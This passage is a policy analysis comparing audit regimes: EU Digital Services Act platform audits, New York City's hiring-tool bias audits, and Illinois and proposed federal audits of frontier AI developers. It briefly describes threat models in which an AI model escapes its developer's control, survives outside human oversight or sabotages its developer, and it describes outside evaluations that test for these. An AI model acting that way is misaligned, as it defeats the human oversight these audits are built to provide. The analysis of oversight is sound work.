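The 2026 audits also have a wider scope. According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, the additions include the code of conduct on disinformation, for platforms that signed it, and the detailed rules on researchers' access to data.

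### How auditors tested recommender controls

A switch that turns off profiling is useful only if it changes what the user sees. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked such controls in four first-round audit reports.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported about the controls |
|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the choice influenced the main parameters |
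| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Confirmed that users could find the options and change them at any time |
| TikTok, KPMG | Could not determine whether the options altered recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period |

KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the audit period. EY described a real test on YouTube but didn't report the size of the effect. For Facebook and Instagram, the published description shows only that the options existed.

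Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok's auditor reached unfavourable conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones on evidence that was no stronger. A reader who compared only the conclusions would rank TikTok last, though the difference may be that its auditor was more candid. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe better tests.

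They propose that auditors use test accounts to see how the recommender responds. At Vidlark, an auditor could create 200 accounts, use half to watch dieting videos and half to watch football, and then turn off profiling on all of them. If the two groups still received clearly different feeds, the switch wouldn't be doing what Vidlark says. Repeating the test every month would reduce the problem that KPMG described, because the auditor would check each version of the recommender in the same way.

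Test accounts can also show whether a platform's explanations are true. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only compared the explanations with TikTok's documents could have missed that these explanations were false.

Auditors took a similar approach to users' ages. Platforms may not show profiling-based advertisements to people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram judged this by the age a user had stated, so they counted a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 as an adult. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published no error rate.

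### X and its auditors

The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023, before any platform had completed an audit under the Act. FTI Consulting then examined X for the first round and wrote a 350-page report, the longest of all. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, as Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

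FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts online could also create risk.

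X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was still investigating, might disagree with the auditor. X hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on obligations under investigation. Of the 19 services audited twice by then, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. This is plausible because BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance recommends withholding judgement in many cases. But the timing alone doesn't prove X's motive, and replacing an auditor can be beneficial. The Act's weakness is that it lets a platform replace its auditor immediately after a critical report without giving a reason or asking permission.

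On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It was the Commission's first fine under the Act. The audits can't have prompted the case, because the Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before FTI's report became public. The Commission based the fine on its own legal findings. FTI's report did give a detailed public account of how X handled systemic risk, which the Commission was still investigating when Albert wrote.

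By December 2026, fines under the Digital Services Act totalled €870 million, according to Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. The shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu accounted for most of that total. AliExpress was fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, its auditor had declined to give a conclusion on its systemic risks because the Commission was investigating them.

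### Skipping what the regulator investigates

Critics complain mainly about that practice. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY's first audit of Facebook reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties on minors and systemic risk. KPMG left six provisions out of its TikTok audit. Readers therefore learned least about the obligations that the Commission had the most reason to suspect the platforms were breaking.

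EY said it could not get enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had issued similar guidance. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work.

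The auditors' argument is stronger against finding a platform compliant than against finding it in breach. If the regulator suspects a breach and the auditor hasn't seen the regulator's evidence, it would be rash to declare the platform compliant with reasonable assurance. But an auditor who finds a breach in the platform's own records doesn't usually need to know what other evidence the regulator has. Auditors could also publish what they tested and found without reaching a conclusion, which would give the public most of the benefit at much less risk to the auditor.

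In early 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. Matheson reports that, in the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often and how long people scroll at night, and that its screen-time tools didn't seem to reduce the risk effectively. TikTok can still contest these findings. An auditor with a legal right to the platform's data could have measured night-time use two years earlier.

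### Who interprets the law

The Act contains many words, such as "timely", "frequently" and "effective", that someone must define before anyone can audit compliance with them. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the Act in substance or told Meta that its definition was inadequate.

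Some of Meta's definitions favor the company. Facebook must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts this definition can check only whether Meta follows it.

In the auditors' defence, they are accountants rather than judges, and the delegated regulation tells platforms to give them the benchmarks the platforms use. KPMG complained that many of those benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to test, and called for more guidance on systemic risk. If every auditor interpreted the Act independently, platforms could also choose the auditor with the most lenient reading. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but sees that as useful, because disagreement between auditors would help regulators and courts work out what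 the law requires. The audits have at least made the companies' definitions public, so outsiders can now object to them.

Courts can also rule on problems that an auditor did not raise. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save a user's choice of a feed without profiling, so people had to keep reselecting it. Anyone with a phone could have found this fault by closing and reopening the app, but EY did not raise it as a problem in its audits. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve the choice, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Meta said it would appeal.

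The audits give even less assurance about how recommenders work. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY did compare YouTube's code and documents with the parameters YouTube had disclosed, but that comparison doesn't test whether the systems cause harm.

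The delegated regulation partly permits this, because it requires auditors to test algorithms only if they still have reasonable doubts after their other work. Holznagel argues that research, press reports and whistleblowers have given auditors of large platforms plenty of reason for doubt. His argument seems strong, since the Commission's investigations are also a reason for doubt, yet auditors have cited them as a reason to stop.

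### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, has a much narrower criterion. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

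The audit looks for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool puts forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 120 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

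A ratio from a small sample can be misleading. With only 40 women and 40 men, the tool would produce the same 0.75 if it put forward 12 women and 16 men. If it treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap of four or more people, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which may not be the employer's cut-off. Suppose 48% of women and 52% of men score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, close to parity. But if men's scores are more spread out, the top tenth might include 13% of the men and only 7% of the women. The audit would not show that an employer interviewing only the top tenth had a ratio of 0.54.

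The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good workers. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability bias either, so an audit could miss that a video interview tool marks down people with a speech impairment.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

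The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that treats a score as one of several equally important factors is exempt, but outsiders can't see how much weight its recruiters give the score in practice. The researchers call this null compliance, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit was required to have one.

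Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with poor results could also have stopped using the tool, changed how recruiters used it so that the law no longer applied, or published nothing and risked a fine. In the theory of unraveling, customers assume the worst about a firm that discloses nothing. Here, there are so many innocent explanations for not publishing that an applicant can't conclude anything from it.

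A second study, *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, who described how lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they are consistent with the small number of published reports.

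### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025.

One reason is that applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Those who do know may have trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place.

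The department had also looked at 32 companies on its own initiative and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. As in Gujarat, a second check suggested that the first had missed a lot, although nobody had ruled on whether the 17 were violations. The staff also found that the department lacked technical expertise and had not used the expertise of the city's technology office.

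A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost an employer up to $546,500. But an employer that expects no one to check has little reason to worry about these fines.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included handling complaints better and investigating more actively. By contrast, in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, which impact ratios measure. Private parties can still sue, and state law still applies.

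Other states have relied more on liability than on required audits. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, the quality or absence of an employer's anti-bias testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects and required them to tell workers when they use AI, but it doesn't require an audit.

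### The two laws side by side

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the law applies | The European Commission, from user numbers | In practice, the employer |
| What the auditor examines | Dozens of duties, many of them open-ended | Impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| Access | A legal right to data, premises and answers | No power to compel employers or vendors |
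| Independence | The platform chooses and pays; limits on other services, length of service and contingent fees | The employer or vendor chooses and pays; no role in making or using the tool, and no job or financial interest with either company |
| Qualifications | Proven expertise, but no licence | None specified |
| What the public sees | The audit, with redactions, and the platform's response | A summary of the results |
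| After a bad result | The platform must respond within a month; the Commission can investigate and fine | Nothing under this law |

The European rules are stronger on almost every point of comparison. Their main disadvantage is an open-ended criterion, which lets an auditor with full access conclude very little. New York's criterion is precise enough for two competent auditors to get the same number from the same data, but that number covers a small part of what can go wrong, and most employers don't publish it.

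Each law could adopt features of the other. New York could require every large employer to state publicly whether and how it uses a hiring tool, so that silence would indicate noncompliance and a false statement would carry a penalty. The Commission could specify a few measurements that every auditor must publish, such as how much a feed changes when a user turns off profiling, or what share of recommendations to the most affected tenth of teenagers promotes dieting. Vidlark's auditor would then have to report those numbers even while declining to give an opinion, and a replacement auditor would have to report the same measurements the next year.

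Neither change would stop a company from choosing its auditor. The Commission could reduce the harm by requiring a platform to explain why it switched auditors and letting the departing auditor respond in public. Assigning auditors, as Gujarat does, would go further, but the Commission would have few to choose from, since three firms did most of the work in the first round. The Commission could consider such changes as part of the six-week consultation it began on 4 December 2026 on how well the Act has worked.

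## Auditors for frontier AI developers

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of companies that train the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York had already passed laws that make such companies publish their safety plans. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois followed their template and added the audit requirement.

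### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act requires audits of frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Vidlark's recommender is not a general-purpose model, so Vidlark would be exempt even if the recommender harmed many teenagers.

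The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This excludes a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

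Each covered developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Illinois lets each developer set its own danger thresholds. Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that can guide a novice through more than half the steps of making a pathogen. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and kept its promise, but the audit doesn't cover whether half is too high a threshold.

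The part of the Act that the audit covers also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who discovered that a company had concealed bad test results could report a breach. The audit doesn't cover the duty to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different part of the Act.

### A qualified auditor without a licence

The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, though few exist for this work.

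The Act doesn't say who judges whether an auditor is competent, and it creates no licence or exam for auditors. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed, but there is no equivalent register of auditors. In practice the developer decides who is qualified, though the attorney general could later argue that an audit by an incompetent firm didn't meet the requirement.

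Under the Act's conflict-of-interest rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but a separate consulting contract might not. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client, whereas the Digital Services Act does, and also restricts the related services an auditor can provide.

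Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers for an outside inspector, like those of the accounting oversight board, to check.

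The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may be unable to check whether the developer has redacted something merely because it is embarrassing.

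Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers would also face a second, more demanding examination by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government.

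| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
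| Who may do the work | Any competent third party without a financial interest | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A verifier with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The federal thresholds would cover a start-up that spends billions on research before it has many customers, but the Illinois thresholds would not. The federal compliance auditor would also have an explicit right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. But only the licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's promises are adequate.

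In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Their leaders want to pass a law on AI, but the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). BillTrack50 notes that the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on auditing. Illinois's law already lets developers comply by following a federal law with equivalent audits, once the state has approved that law for the purpose.

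### Applying for a licence

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would have to submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change
- any subcontractors it would use
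- the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves the details of the independence test to regulations, which must require verifiers to disclose their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill doesn't say how much of a verifier's income may come from AI companies. Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, so a specialist firm could earn all its income from the industry it must be independent of.

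This process would let verifiers compete on methods, and the government could approve several at once. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers it to setting detailed technical standards in law, because standards written in 2026 could be useless for the models of 2028. However, two verifiers with approved plans could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

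Verifiers might disagree even if they used the same tests, because under the bill a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is difficult to judge. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might enable an attack that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the attack would cost $10 trillion, and the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of an attack is below 1%. No existing test can distinguish between a 0.5% chance and a 2% chance, so one verifier might estimate 0.5% and approve the precautions while another estimates 2% and rejects them.

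### Reports to government and developer

A verifier would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks called for that. The lead assessor would sign the report and certify that it omits nothing material. The verifier would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't press for changes to a finished report before officials saw it.

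The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government its response and the verifier's opinion. It would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Unlike Illinois, the federal government could read the unredacted version and the evidence behind it.

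If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained a new ability, the bill would also give it seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

### Losing a licence

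The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence on any of these grounds:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the verification rules.
- Models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

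A verifier could keep its licence after such a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This exception is fair, but it would reward a verifier for listing every conceivable weakness, and a developer may struggle to pick out the important recommendations from a long list.

The threat of losing a licence also depends on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose each client is worth the same profit, *V*, over the coming years, and an honest report carries a chance *s* of losing the client. Honesty then costs *sV* on average, while a verifier with *n* clients would lose *nV* along with its licence. For a verifier that cares only about money, honesty pays if the chance of losing the licence for a lenient report is greater than

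*s* / *n*.

If *s* is 60%, as in the earlier example of Vidlark's auditor, a verifier with 100 clients would be honest as long as the chance was above 0.6%. With two clients, the chance would have to exceed 30%. Only about five companies train frontier models at this scale, so no verifier could have many clients among them.

Catastrophes are also rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years without a visible failure. The bill lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which could raise the chance of exposing a lenient one. These assessments would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat, especially if a different verifier did them.

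Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland over PIP's breast implants would probably have lost under such a rule, because their case rested on negligence. Without this immunity, few firms would accept the work and few insurers would cover them, because one mistake could cost billions. But the immunity also makes loss of the licence the main penalty for careless verification.

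### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

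The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) says in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it makes self-regulation the US government's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

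The accord is in one respect more ambitious than the Illinois law, because the outside assessor would examine whether controls work, not just whether the company follows its framework. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give a team of specialists access to its models for six months, while the other might pay the consultancy that designed its controls to review a folder of documents.

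Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if AI companies adopted the minimum qualifications she recommends. Her description of the gap is still correct, and closing it is urgent because AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". By then, his company was already promoting a federal bill. Under a draft leaked in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

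Registration would at least let the public know who the evaluators are, which the Illinois law does not do. But the reports on the draft mention no test of evaluators' methods or independence like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The draft also gives evaluators more time to warn the government of an imminent danger. They would have 72 hours after completing their assessment, whereas the FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when the verifier identifies the danger. If an evaluator discovered a danger in the second week of a three-month assessment, the warning could come more than two months later than under the FRONTIER Act.

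*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after similar criticism from other safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

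*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the development of frontier AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

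Embedded evaluators are the most unusual of the five by auditing standards. They are outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. An evaluator who reads the internal discussion of a new model every day could notice a problem months before an annual auditor would. The evaluator could also see a model that the company uses only in-house.

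But an auditor who works beside the same engineers every day may come to see things as they do. In the factory audits described earlier, teams that included a returning auditor reported fewer violations. America's nuclear regulator, which has a similar arrangement, guards against this by employing its resident inspectors itself and moving them to another plant after at most seven years. Under a voluntary scheme, the AI company can end the arrangement at any time.

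### Whether enough auditors exist

NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, objects that these audits have no standards and no certified auditors. Supporters of required audits reply that demand will create both. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

NetChoice is largely right about the present. Nobody licenses auditors of frontier AI, so there is no official count. A handful of specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous behaviour, as do government institutes in Britain and the United States. Accredited bodies such as BSI and Schellman examine how companies manage AI. The British AI assurance market has 524 companies, but few of them could test a frontier model.

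Current outside assessments also cover only part of what the new laws require. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it examined whether the model could dangerously accelerate AI research, survive on its own outside human control, or sabotage its developer. It did not assess the risk of biological weapons or the company's defences against theft. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the text METR published. An auditor in Illinois would also need other skills, such as reading records of decisions and testing internal controls.

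Few organisations have both kinds of expertise, so mixed teams seem likely. Desai describes an early example for AI agents, in which the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC combine a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests.

To account for the shortage, the FRONTIER Act would not require the largest developers to have a verifier until one year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take on clients. This delay would avoid a bottleneck like the one that followed Europe's reform of medical device rules. But if no suitable organisation applied, the requirement would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

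Demand alone might not create enough verifiers, because there are so few customers. If five developers each bought two reports a year at $1 million apiece, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately thorough audit, they would spend $10 million a year. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in salary and other expenses, they could fund 25 people, far fewer than the hundreds of employees that Stein and colleagues think public bodies might need.

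Developers could afford to pay far more. Employing 250 specialists at the same cost per person would require each of the five developers to pay $20 million a year. A developer in the bill's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the fee would be at most 0.6% of its AI spending. The number of verifiers therefore depends mainly on how thorough an examination the law requires, since developers have little reason to pay for more than that. Training people with the right skills would still take time, and verifiers would have to compete with developers to hire them.

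### Private verifiers or public inspectors

Some critics worry less about a shortage of verifiers than about how verifiers would compete. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more accommodating one, as X was able to do with its auditor in Europe. A verifier with five potential clients could lose a fifth of its possible market if one of them left. If several verifiers had spare capacity, they might find it easiest to attract clients by recommending fewer corrections.

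The bill has some defences against this. Reports go straight to the government, a verifier must disclose any limits on its access, and officials can order a second assessment. These measures make leniency riskier but don't remove the incentive for it. Congress could go further by letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers, as Gujarat does with its auditors, although there would be few verifiers to choose from.

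Public inspectors would not depend on developers for contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Inspecting five companies is much more manageable than inspecting thousands of food plants. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing systems, also want public bodies directly involved. Government staff can use classified information, such as which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest.

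The main argument against government auditing is that governments may be unable to hire and keep the necessary experts. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a framework that requires a government test before release but lets the developer go ahead if the test isn't finished by a deadline. If the testing agency had too few staff, developers could wait for the deadline and release their systems without a completed test. Political pressure is another risk, especially under a president who wants AI companies to police themselves.

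Private verifiers don't fully avoid that danger, because a political appointee would grant and revoke their licences. The government would also still need its own experts, because the Under Secretary would have to judge whether a verifier's methods were adequate and whether new models had made them obsolete. Officials who couldn't run the tests themselves would have to rely on the verifiers to answer both questions.
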